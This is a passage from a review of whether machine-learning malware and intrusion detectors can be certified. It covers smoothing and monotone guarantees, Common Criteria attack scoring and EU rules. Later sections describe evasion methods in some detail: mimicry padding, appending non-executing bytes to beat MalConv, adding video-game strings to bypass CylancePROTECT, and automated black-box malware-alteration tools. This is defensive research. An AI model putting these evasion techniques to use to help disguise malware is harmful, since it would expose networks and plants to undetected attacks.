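| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

MalConv without smoothing was 98.9% accurate. The main result with smoothing is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Smoothing reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, a second collection, where it fell from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median radius of 68 bytes.

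The medians are almost equal to the largest possible values, so a better neural network would hardly increase them. Deleting more of each file would, but this soon reaches a limit. If k bytes of a file remain after deletion on average, the largest radius is about 0.69/k of the file's length. In a file of 250,000 bytes, a deletion rate of 99.5% leaves 1,250 bytes, so the largest radius is about 0.055% of the file's length. To cover changes to 1% of a file, the detector would have to recognise malware from about 69 scattered bytes.

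Huang and colleagues can improve on this somewhat by treating the malicious and benign labels differently. Attackers have little reason to make benign files look malicious, so the detector can flag a file on a minority of the votes. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same overall accuracy. The method can also count edits in machine instructions instead of bytes, so replacing a long instruction counts as one edit.

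Huang and colleagues defend the usefulness of a certified distance of 128 bytes with a test of YARA, a widely used tool that matches files against hand-written rules. In 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule. This shows that small edits can defeat hand-written rules, but attackers of learned detectors often change far more. When they ran six published attacks without a cap on edits, four went well beyond the certified distance. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six better than plain MalConv did, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from a test rather than a proof.

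A fixed deletion rate also suits some file lengths better than others. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer inputs so that about the same amount survives. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who lengthens the input also changes its deletion rate, and the certificate has to check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius. On four collections of text, including reviews and emails, the mean radius grew by more than 50% on average, and accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. The paper includes no tests on programs, so it gives no radius in bytes for malware. A longer program would presumably get a larger radius, but if the same number of bytes survives, that radius is still about the same tiny share of the file.

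### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Gimenez and colleagues drop the limit on size and instead restrict the kinds of change an attacker can make, allowing any number of them. They call a detector robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every version of that program that the permitted changes can produce.

Proposition 1 gives a way to build such a detector. Suppose that the permitted changes can raise a program's features but never lower them, and that the detector is monotone, meaning its score never falls when a feature rises. An altered program then scores at least as high as the original, so if the original was above the alarm threshold, the altered one is too. This proof uses no votes or radius, and it applies to every program that the detector flags.

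Conversely, Proposition 2 shows that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that works on suitably reprocessed features, so in principle requiring a detector to be monotone doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. However, the proof constructs the new features from the robust detector's scores, so a developer would already need a robust detector to apply this result.

In practice, it is hard to find features whose values attackers can only raise. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 by hand. Some record signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. Others, such as the number of sections or imported functions, are hard to reduce automatically. They rejected proportions because an attacker who adds text of one kind lowers the share of every other kind. EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows programs, has several thousand features, many of them proportions.

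They trained their models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. AUC in the table below is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Features | AUC | Programs that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
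| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. The better of the two certified models has an AUC of 76.2%, which means it ranks nearly a quarter of pairs of malicious and benign programs in the wrong order, and it would raise many false alarms on a real network. Attackers could lower some of the features used by the monotone models on EMBER and disguised more than a quarter of the programs, which shows that Proposition 1 needs both of its conditions. An ordinary neural network on the 40 features also survived every attack. Much of the protection in these tests therefore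 came from the choice of features. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which has no guarantee.

The ERDALT framework tries to learn suitable features automatically. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of each function changes but their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for such combinations. A linear layer learns them from 1,033 examples of altered programs, and a monotone network then scores the result. Proposition 3 states that ERDALT is robust if there are only finitely many ways in which a permitted change can move the features, and the training data include them all. No real collection of attacks can be known to be complete, so ERDALT is only empirically robust. It reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER features and resisted attack on 96.0% of programs. The assumption of finitely many movements is also doubtful, because the effect of added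 bytes on a feature that measures a proportion depends on the file.

Monotonicity had also greatly reduced the accuracy of earlier detectors. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) mentions a monotone detector that caught 62% of malware when its developers tested it over time on more than 1.1 million programs. The same paper trained monotone detectors on a small set of PDF files, and their accuracy averaged 99%, which suggests that small collections can make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

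The most recent attempt reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. Ordinary detectors add up the evidence from an app's features, so an attacker can outweigh the malicious features by adding enough harmless ones. MalSets gives each feature 200 scores, keeps the highest value of each score across the app, and combines these maximums using non-negative weights. Adding features can raise the maximums but cannot lower them.

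Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on the 30 months to December 2024. None of five kinds of additive attack evaded any monotone detector, as the proof requires. The white-box attack had a success rate of at least 95.7% against all but one of the established detectors without the monotone property, and 64.4% against the remaining one. The monotone detectors had lower F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. MalSets reached 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotone constraint. Other monotone detectors lost between 23% and 65% of their F1. Even 48.1% is low, probably because the test covers years of drift and only about a tenth of the apps are malicious.

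A monotone detector loses accuracy because no feature can count in a program's favour. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, the detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues found this problem in 32% of malware when the detector used only 10,000 features, and in 3% when it used all of them. The constraint has a clear advantage for certification because it is part of the model's design. An owner can retrain the detector every month and keep the guarantee, provided the features still meet the same condition. A radius, by contrast, must be recalculated for every file and every new model.

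### A radius over program features

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) again use a radius, this time over 2,381 EMBER features, which they divide into groups of about 50. For each vote, the detector sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, adds normal noise with σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features, and labels the result. After 50 votes, it computes a lower bound p on the majority label's share and reports the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

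Even if all 50 votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.82 and the radius about 0.28. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes noise on every feature an attacker might change, but here any given feature is neither zeroed nor given noise in about 72% of the copies. Suppose the model flags a program whenever one feature is below 5, and a malicious program has the value 4.99. About 96% of the votes will be for malicious, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. If an attacker raises the feature to 5.01, the 72% of copies in which it is unchanged are all classified as benign, and the decision flips. This change of 0.02 is well within the stated radius, so the radius is not a valid guarantee.

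Even a valid radius of 0.28 would cover few changes to a program, because many program features are counts. Adding one imported function changes a count by 1, unless the developer rescales the features.

Giri and colleagues also tested real rewriting with PyMetaEngine, which changes a program's code but keeps its behaviour. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs and the smoothed one 99.86%, so smoothing helped very little against rewriting alone. It made a large difference only when they also added artificial noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, recall was 84.14% without smoothing and 99.60% with it. It is not known whether any working program has those noisy features.

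The results also don't show that rewritten programs stay inside the radius. For most of them, Giri and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 99% between the old features and the new. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, but the radius limits the distance between them. Two lists of equal geometric length with a similarity of exactly 99% are still apart by about 14% of that length. That distance is within the radius of 0.28 only if the length is below 2, and a single feature that counts a few imports would make the length greater than 2.

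### The attacker each guarantee assumes

The guarantees for window voting, random deletion and monotone detectors hold even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Huang and colleagues make this explicit for *RS-Del*, and allow the attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the source of randomness. The assumptions differ over what the attacker can do to the program:

| Guarantee | Changes covered | Changes not covered |
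|---|---|---|
| Window voting | One altered or added block, up to a certified size | Edits scattered over many windows |
| *RS-Del* | Single-byte edits anywhere, typically up to about 137 | A large added section |
| Monotone detector with 40 features | Any number of changes that lower no feature | Removal of imports or other features |
| MalSets | Any number of additions to an app | Removal and obfuscation |

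ERDALT and the method of Giri and colleagues are missing from the table because neither has a working guarantee for real programs.

An attacker with the source code can rewrite a program and recompile it, which usually changes bytes throughout the file. Window voting and *RS-Del* do not exclude this attacker, but the recompiled program rarely stays within their limits on how much a file can change. The monotone detector of Gimenez and colleagues excludes attackers with the source code, because they could remove imports and so lower features that are meant only to rise. Gimenez and colleagues argue that many attackers lack the source code, because criminals often rent malware from its authors.

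The assumption may fail even for those criminals. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs, can hide part of the program's contents from a detector. Packing does not require the source code, and if it hides imports, a feature's value falls and Proposition 1 no longer applies. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible but leave them out of their threat model. The assumption is weakest for industrial control, where someone who writes a program to attack one plant has the source code from the start.

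## The case for graded certification by testing

No robustness certificate yet covers every way an attacker can rewrite a program. Supporters of graded testing accept this because hardly any security product is proven secure. An American safe with a TL-30 rating, for example, belongs to a model that kept out testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes of working time. Buyers don't take the rating to mean that the safe is unbreakable, but they learn roughly what tools and time a burglar would need and can decide whether that is enough protection for the contents.

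Evaluators can grade the security of computer products in a similar way. They attack the product, estimate the least effort a successful attack would take, and judge whether the attackers it is claimed to resist could manage that. The main rules for this are the Common Criteria, an international standard under which many governments recognise one another's certificates. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out how evaluators should work and score an attack. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the method as ISO/IEC 18045. In May 2026 they replaced their 2022 edition with *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which updates the terminology and the evaluators' tasks. The points and bands below come from the 2022 edition, but an evaluator would use the edition that the certification scheme has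 adopted.

No author makes the full case for authorised bodies certifying learned detectors this way. The case has to be assembled from rules that evaluators wrote for other products, and it has three main parts.

A proof covers only a stated set of changes to the input, whereas evaluators under the Common Criteria must consider any possible attack, whatever its method. They also attack the whole product, including the software that extracts the features, while a proof usually covers only the model.

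A grade is also easier for a plant manager to use. The manager can compare "an expert with two months to work" with the people who might attack the site, but it is hard to say whether a radius of 0.3, or 128 edited bytes, is enough for a waterworks.

Finally, the method allows for remaining weaknesses. The Common Criteria call a known weakness residual if exploiting it requires a stronger attack than the product claims to resist. Every learned detector misclassifies some inputs, so a scheme that tolerated no weaknesses could not certify any of them. Under grading, a vendor can admit that evasion is possible and still make an honest claim about how difficult it is.

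### How evaluators score an attack

Attack potential is the sum of points for five factors:

| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 up to a day, 1 up to a week, 2 up to two weeks, 4 up to a month, 7 up to two months, rising to 19 beyond six months |
| Expertise | General knowledge of such products and of attack methods | 0 layman, 3 proficient, 6 expert, 8 experts in several fields |
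| Knowledge of the product | How closely the developer guards the information the attack needs | 0 public, 3 restricted, 7 sensitive, 11 critical |
| Window of opportunity | Access the attack needs, in time or in number of samples | 0 unlimited, 1 easy, 4 moderate, 10 difficult |
| Equipment | Hardware and software the attack needs | 0 standard, 4 specialised, 7 bespoke, 9 several bespoke kinds |

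A developer shares restricted information with other firms under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive information within specified teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. Access is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than 100 samples, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least 100 samples. It is rated "none" if the attack needs more access than anyone could get. Evaluators give that attack no points because they treat it as impossible where the product is meant to be used.

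Evaluators list the possible attack scenarios, score each on paper and run tests where they need to confirm the analysis. They then look at the scenarios that succeeded. The score of each one limits which level of vulnerability analysis the product can reach. These levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still reach |
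|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product is considered resistant only to attackers in the bands below the one in which it was beaten. If an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, which requires High attack potential, the product resists attackers only up to Moderate and fails AVA_VAN.5. It fails even if that was the only attack that succeeded.

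The levels also differ in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.2 the search has no fixed structure. At AVA_VAN.3 evaluators concentrate on parts of the design that worry them, and at the top two levels they work through all the evidence according to a plan. More importantly for learned detectors, the Common Criteria do not expect evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 to know conference papers or university theses. Much of what is known about evasion is in conference papers, so an evaluator at these levels could follow the rules without trying a published evasion attack.

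A certificate gives no assurance against attackers stronger than those the evaluation considered. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation gives assurance against Basic attackers and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses only if exploiting them takes more than Basic but less than Moderate potential. A buyer who expects a Moderate attacker therefore cannot learn from the certificate whether the product would resist, even if the evaluators suspected that someone slightly better equipped would find the attack simple.

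Some Common Criteria certificates don't involve this kind of grading. In a technical report on the revised standards, ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation from specification-based evaluation, in which evaluators check the product against prescribed requirements and tests. The case for graded certification rests on attack-based evaluation.

### The same evasion by two attackers

Suppose that a plant uses a learned detector of malicious traffic, and that an intruder already inside the network wants to send harmful traffic that the detector would normally flag. The intruder can succeed by altering the traffic in a certain way. One attacker has bought the same product and extracted the model from it. The other has no copy and can see only whether an alarm sounds, perhaps because the network then cuts the connection. The points in this example are illustrative and don't come from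 any evaluation:

| Factor | Attacker with a copy of the model | Attacker who sees only alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Up to two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 9 (Basic) | 23 (High) |

The attacker with a copy of the detector does nearly all the work offline and needs the plant's network only to run the finished attack. The attacker without a copy has to work by trial and error on the live network for more than a month. Both end up sending the same traffic past the same detector, but it fails every level if evaluators allow for the first attacker and reaches AVA_VAN.4 if they consider only the second.

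One successful attack is enough to fail the detector, so it will fail unless the evaluation excludes attackers who have a copy of the model. The vendor can exclude them openly in the security target, which it writes before the evaluation to state what the product claims to do and against whom. The Common Criteria let the vendor specify what attackers know and possess, so it could claim resistance only to attackers without the model. A hospital that reads only the level on the certificate would not notice this condition.

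Small changes in the assumptions also move the result:

| Change to the example | New total | Levels still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| With a copy, but the attacker is only proficient | 6 | None |
| With a copy, but the model details are restricted | 12 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| With a copy, but the work takes two months | 14 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| With a copy, but the model details are critical | 20 | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
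| Alarms only, finished in just under a month | 14 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| Alarms only, finished in a day | 7 | None |

Keeping the model secret can add up to 11 points to a detector's score, enough to raise it from no level to AVA_VAN.4 without any change to how well it detects. This conflicts with the principle, which Pierazzi and colleagues took from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on a secret design. It is also doubtful that a model counts as known to only a few individuals if the vendor ships it in every unit. A fairer score would treat the model's details as public and add points for the time and equipment needed to extract the model from a unit.

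Evaluators of other products have faced a similar problem. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adapts the scoring to one kind of hardware. Another ENISA guide has rules for testing "open samples", copies whose secrets the evaluator already knows, and for calculating attack potential afterward. Evaluators of detectors could likewise test with access to the model, then add to the score for the resources an attacker would need to obtain it.

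For the attacker who sees only alarms, the result depends mostly on how long the plant tolerates the attempts. If the staff would notice and remove the intruder within a week, an attack that needs a month of tries is impossible, and the right rating is "none". Whether they notice depends on the false-positive rate. An intruder who causes 50 alarms a day stands out in a control room that normally gets five, but not in one that gets 10,000. The Common Criteria allow a rating of "none" where guards patrol a known site, but not where attackers can reach the product remotely or where its physical surroundings are unknown. A plant could claim this protection when assessing its own system, but a vendor certifying a product for the open market mostly could not, because it usually can't know which kind of control room the product will end up in.

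### Security levels for industrial equipment

Plant owners are more likely to know the grades of IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial automation. It describes four levels by the attacker that each should keep out:

| Security level | Violation to protect against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
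| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

An owner divides the plant into zones, sets a target security level for each, and buys equipment that can meet it. Like grading by attack potential, this approach is appealing because it doesn't require a bottling line to resist the attackers who might target a national grid.

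Motivation helps define the IEC levels but earns no points under the Common Criteria, which note that outside the extremes it is difficult to turn motivation into a probability of attack. They add that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise and resources. A grid operator who plans for such an attacker would presumably want AVA_VAN.5. At that level no attack worth less than 25 points may succeed, but both attackers in the example succeed with attacks worth less than that.

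A more important difference is how a product earns its level. Under IEC 62443, a component or system reaches a level mainly by having the security functions that the standard lists for that level. From level 2 upwards, a control system must be able to monitor its security mechanisms continuously and to detect and report breaches. An intrusion detector helps a plant meet this requirement. The requirement does not specify how hard the detector must be to evade, so a plant can reach level 4 for this requirement with a detector that any expert could evade. The part of the standard for developers does call for penetration testing, in which testers attack the product as an intruder would, and they could try evasion. But the product's level does not depend on how many days they need to evade it.

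### What present rules require

None of the main rules that bear on intrusion detectors sets a test of evasion, though two leave room for one.

The main law in Europe is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act lists intrusion detection systems as important products in class II, the stricter of two classes. According to its preamble, such systems need a third-party assessment, but a product that merely includes one does not need it for that reason. The classification depends on the product's core function, so a process detector sold as a small part of a supervisory system may escape the stricter class. A detector that a plant builds for its own use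 will also escape it, because the Act applies only to products placed on the market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives technical descriptions of the categories, which makers can use to check a particular product.

A class II manufacturer can show compliance in three ways. It can ask a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, to examine the design, and then show that production follows it. It can ask the body to approve its whole quality system. Or, where a suitable scheme exists, it can obtain a European cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" assurance level or higher. Malware scanners are in class I, whose manufacturers may assess their own products if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. These are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and a product that follows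 one is presumed to meet the law.

The Act covers evasion only implicitly. It requires products to have a level of security appropriate to the risks, reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and undergo regular security tests. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and treats it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. An evasion that works on a real network seems to fit this definition. But counting every published evasion might prevent manufacturers from selling many learned detectors, while counting none would let them sell detectors they knew were easy to fool. Under a graded scheme, an assessor could take a middle course and treat an evasion as exploitable only if the attack potential it requires is below a certain level.

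The draft standard for this category, *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026) from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, doesn't obviously settle the question. The headings of its technical requirements include known vulnerabilities, default settings, updates, access control, confidentiality, logging and the validation of attack signatures. None mentions detection accuracy or evasion, although the standard lists threat detection among the product's functions. An assessor who wanted to test evasion would probably have to do so under a general heading, such as the one on an appropriate level of cybersecurity. These requirements protect the detector's own software by making it hard for an intruder to log in or install a false update. That protection is worth having, but it doesn't establish whether the detector recognises an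 attack.

In Lithuania, for example, the comment period held on ETSI's behalf for this draft closed on 28 September 2026. *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that as of 11 November all 17 drafts ETSI had put out for comment were awaiting a formal vote, and the EU had not yet cited any standard for the Act. A more general standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), is due to be published in February 2027. There is still a little time to add a test of evasion.

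The Act excludes products covered by the European Union's two regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. It therefore does not cover an infusion pump or a detector built into one. It does cover a separate detector that a hospital buys to monitor its network, unless the manufacturer intends the detector for a medical purpose. The United States has its own security rules for medical devices.

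Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, including, where appropriate, through defences against evasion, meaning inputs designed to make a model err. AI systems are high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. On this reading, Article 15 does not apply to a pure intrusion detector at a water works, though it may apply to a model that controls the pumps. It is less clear whether it applies to a detector that can also shut a valve, because such a detector does not serve cybersecurity alone.

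The European Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), a voluntary scheme established by Implementing Regulation 2024/482, comes closest to grading resistance to evasion. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) notes that the regulation's annexes referred to older editions of the two international standards behind the scheme. A certificate at "substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and one at "high" to AVA_VAN.3 or above. Evaluators must look for ways to defeat the functions claimed in the security target. Evasion is arguably one of these ways if the vendor claims that its product detects certain attacks, but not if the vendor claims only that the product inspects traffic and records the results, because a missed attack would not contradict that claim. A "substantial" certificate would satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act where certification is an available route to compliance, so a vendor could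 meet the law through an evaluation whose evaluators need not know the research on evasion.

In North America, operators of the more important parts of the power grid must follow CIP-015, a standard on internal network security monitoring. The US energy regulator approved its first version in June 2025. Operators must collect data on activity inside their protected networks, use at least one method to detect anomalies, and evaluate what they find. The standard lets them choose the method and does not require a learned detector, a minimum detection rate, or a test of evasion. An operator could comply with a detector that every serious intruder would evade, as long as the monitoring ran and someone followed up the alarms.

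In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology. It encourages operators to test AI systems before relying on them and to keep checking them afterwards. But it sets no standard attack, score or pass mark for evasion, so operators who followed all of it would still have to decide how hard to attack their own detectors.

### Statistical weaknesses and copied attacks

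Critics can object that evaluators devised these scores for products that don't change and whose flaws are either present or absent. If a firewall lets in anyone who sends a certain malformed packet, the maker can remove that flaw. A learned detector has no single flaw to remove. It might miss one altered attack in 20, then a different one in 20 after retraining, and the points table doesn't account for how often an attack works.

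The Common Criteria already include a worked example of scoring an attack that depends on chance. It concerns a system protected by a passcode of four to six digits. Each digit must be different and simple sequences are forbidden, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case of four digits. The system locks after repeated failures, which limits an attacker to about 60 attempts an hour. Guessing the passcode takes 2,513 attempts on average, or roughly 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can do this within a week, so the attack gets a score of 1. The calculation uses the limit on attempts to convert a probability into a time, and evaluators could do the same for a detector. But they can't count a detector's blind spots in advance as they can count possible passcodes, so they would have to estimate the success rate by attacking the detector.

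Suppose that evaluators launch 300 independent attacks of one kind and the detector flags them all. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would catch all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of such attacks. But at a miss rate of 1%, an intruder who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of evading detection at least once. A useful grade would have to state the miss rate, the number of attempts the plant will tolerate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

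There is a precedent in biometrics. ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard for testing how well face and fingerprint systems detect fakes, has evaluators report error rates separately for each type of fake, so that a serious weakness isn't hidden by a good average. They also report how often the system rejects genuine users. But even with separate rates, the 1% above holds only for attacks like the 300 that the evaluators tried. A real attacker will look for the kind of attack that works best, and a skilled team may need months to find it. Graded testing has always depended on the testers' skill, but they can learn less from inspecting the design of a learned detector, so the grade depends more on their ingenuity.

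The harder objection is that attacks can be copied. The general method adds the effort of discovering an attack to the effort of carrying it out. In the example, the attacker who saw only alarms scored 23 points, mostly for two months of trying. If that attacker publishes the altered traffic, another can replay it at a second plant with the same model. The second attacker needs less than a day, no expertise and only standard equipment, and scores 1 point for access. A certificate based on the 23 points would therefore overstate the effort needed to attack every plant after the first.

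The Common Criteria assume that a discovered attack yields a script that works on another copy of the product, and they note that freely shared tools let people with little expertise carry out attacks that once needed experts. Their general table still gives one total, but the smartcard method rates identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices. The method gives up to 6 points for the time taken to find the attack and up to 10 for the time taken to repeat it. An attack that took a year to find but takes a minute to repeat therefore gets few points for the repetition. GlobalPlatform's working group also describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" for connected devices, where remote attacks matter much more than physical ones.

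Graded certification of detectors would need at least to score the difficulty of discovering an evasion separately from the difficulty of exploiting it. For a model that many sites share, the grade should probably rely on the exploitation score alone. A site that trains its own model is in a better position, because an evasion found elsewhere may not work there. Evaluators can test this by training several copies of the detector on different data and trying each successful attack on all of them. If most attacks work on most copies, training separately protects very little, and the difficulty of discovery should count for little in the grade.

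Updates also help somewhat. GlobalPlatform contrasts smartcards, which owners often cannot update, with connected devices, which vendors regularly patch. A vendor that learns of an evasion can retrain the detector within days. But unlike a patch, which usually closes an ordinary flaw, retraining on one evasion may leave similar ones open, and the new model needs a new evaluation. The table may also need revision for each technology. The Common Criteria describe its values as "not mathematically proven" and state that evaluators may have to adjust them, as they have for smartcards and some other hardware.

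Repeated evaluations can be faster than a full Common Criteria evaluation. CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European method in which evaluators plan the work for each task in advance. The method includes penetration testing and a calculation of attack potential. A certification scheme could require a short evaluation like this after every substantial retraining. This might be affordable for a vendor with one model and a thousand customers, but much less so for a water works that trains its own model every month. The water works could instead keep the certified version in service for a year, but it would have to accept the effects of drift.

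## The case against certification: the record of evasion

Graded testing can work only if evaluators can attack a detector for a few weeks and learn roughly how hard it would be for others to evade. Opponents of certification think the history of the field shows that they can't. For more than twenty years, researchers have built detectors, tested them against the attacks of the day and reported good results, and other researchers have then evaded them with attacks designed for the purpose. If that pattern holds, a certificate means only that nobody on the evaluation team thought of the right attack. No single author makes this whole argument. It has to be put together from the results of people who publish evasion attacks, most of whom ask for better tests rather than an end to certification.

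### Attacks that imitate normal behaviour

In 2002 Wagner and Soto attacked pH, a detector that learned which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes and reacted to unfamiliar ones. They assumed an attacker who knew how pH worked and what it had learned. Such an attacker could pad an attack with calls that did nothing, so that every short sequence looked familiar and the attack still worked. They called this a mimicry attack. They gave one worked example, against a file-transfer server, and did not report a success rate.

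Fogla and colleagues applied the idea to network traffic in 2006. Their target was PAYL, a detector that learned how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. The attacker knew PAYL's method but not its trained values, and estimated those from a sample of normal traffic. As in the earlier work, they demonstrated the evasion on only one attack, a known one against a Windows media server. They encoded it so that its byte frequencies resembled normal ones, and included code to decode it on arrival.

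Each detector measured one aspect of behaviour, and an attacker could make that aspect look normal while still carrying out the attack. Later detectors measure far more aspects, but opponents of certification see this as only a difference of degree.

### Malware models and a commercial product

Researchers have also evaded detectors that use deep learning. In 2018 Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from raw bytes, with full access to the model. Padding the end of malicious programs with bytes that never execute let them evade the network about 60% of the time.

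Later tools needed only a detector's verdicts. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) collects results reported by the developers of several tools. EMBER here means a widely used open model trained on the feature set of the same name.

| Tool | Success against open models | Result against commercial antivirus products |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | 10–24% | Products flagging a typical file fell by more than half |
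| AMG | 53.84% (EMBER), 11.41% (MalConv) | 2.31% success on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% | 32–48% success |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% (EMBER) | 92.63% and 98.52% success on two products |

All four tools are designed to keep the program working. AMG's design emphasizes this most, and its evasion rates are fairly low, so some of the higher rates may include programs that no longer run.

Košťál and Jureček then ran five such tools themselves and kept the best altered version of each program, as a real attacker would. In one collection, 18,441 of the 18,750 programs that the 2018 EMBER model had flagged (98.4%) evaded it after being altered. In a second collection, 92.2% did. They did not check whether the altered programs still ran, and they acknowledge that the tools sometimes produce faulty files.

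The model was also easy to evade. At the threshold they used, it flagged only 42% of the unaltered files in the first collection. A newer model, trained on data from 2023 and 2024, flagged 97.6% of the same files, and the tools were much less successful against it. Most of ten leading commercial products also resisted the tools. Success against one old, open model is therefore poor evidence about a current product, and AMG's drop from 53.84% to 2.31% supports the same conclusion.

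Commercial products have failed too. In 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, examined CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that its maker promoted for its use of machine learning. The researchers had a copy of the product, as any customer would. They found that it strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game, so they added text from the game to malicious files. The product then let through all ten programs on a list of that May's most common malware, and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. The added text never ran, so the programs worked as before. The maker denied that the bypass was universal and began to correct the product within days.

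The weakness apparently came from an allowance the maker had added to prevent false alarms, not from the main model. A proof about the model alone would not have revealed it. Evaluators who attacked the whole product might have found it, so supporters of graded testing can also cite the case. But customers had been using the product for years before anyone published the flaw.

Public contests removed the doubt about whether altered programs still worked. In 2019 the organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, gave entrants three open malware-detection models and fifty malicious programs to get past each of them. The organisers ran the altered programs on isolated machines to confirm that they behaved as before. The winner, William Fleshman, evaded all three models with all fifty programs. One of the models was a version of MalConv that Fleshman had helped to invent, designed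 so that adding bytes could not make a program look more benign. In the contests that Microsoft and its partners ran from 2020 to 2022, entrants attacking the malware detectors saw only verdicts, and the organisers broke ties by the number of queries.

### Malware that about 70 products missed

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected malicious files that had already escaped detection. They used VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products, and found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged when VirusTotal scanned them again a month or more later.

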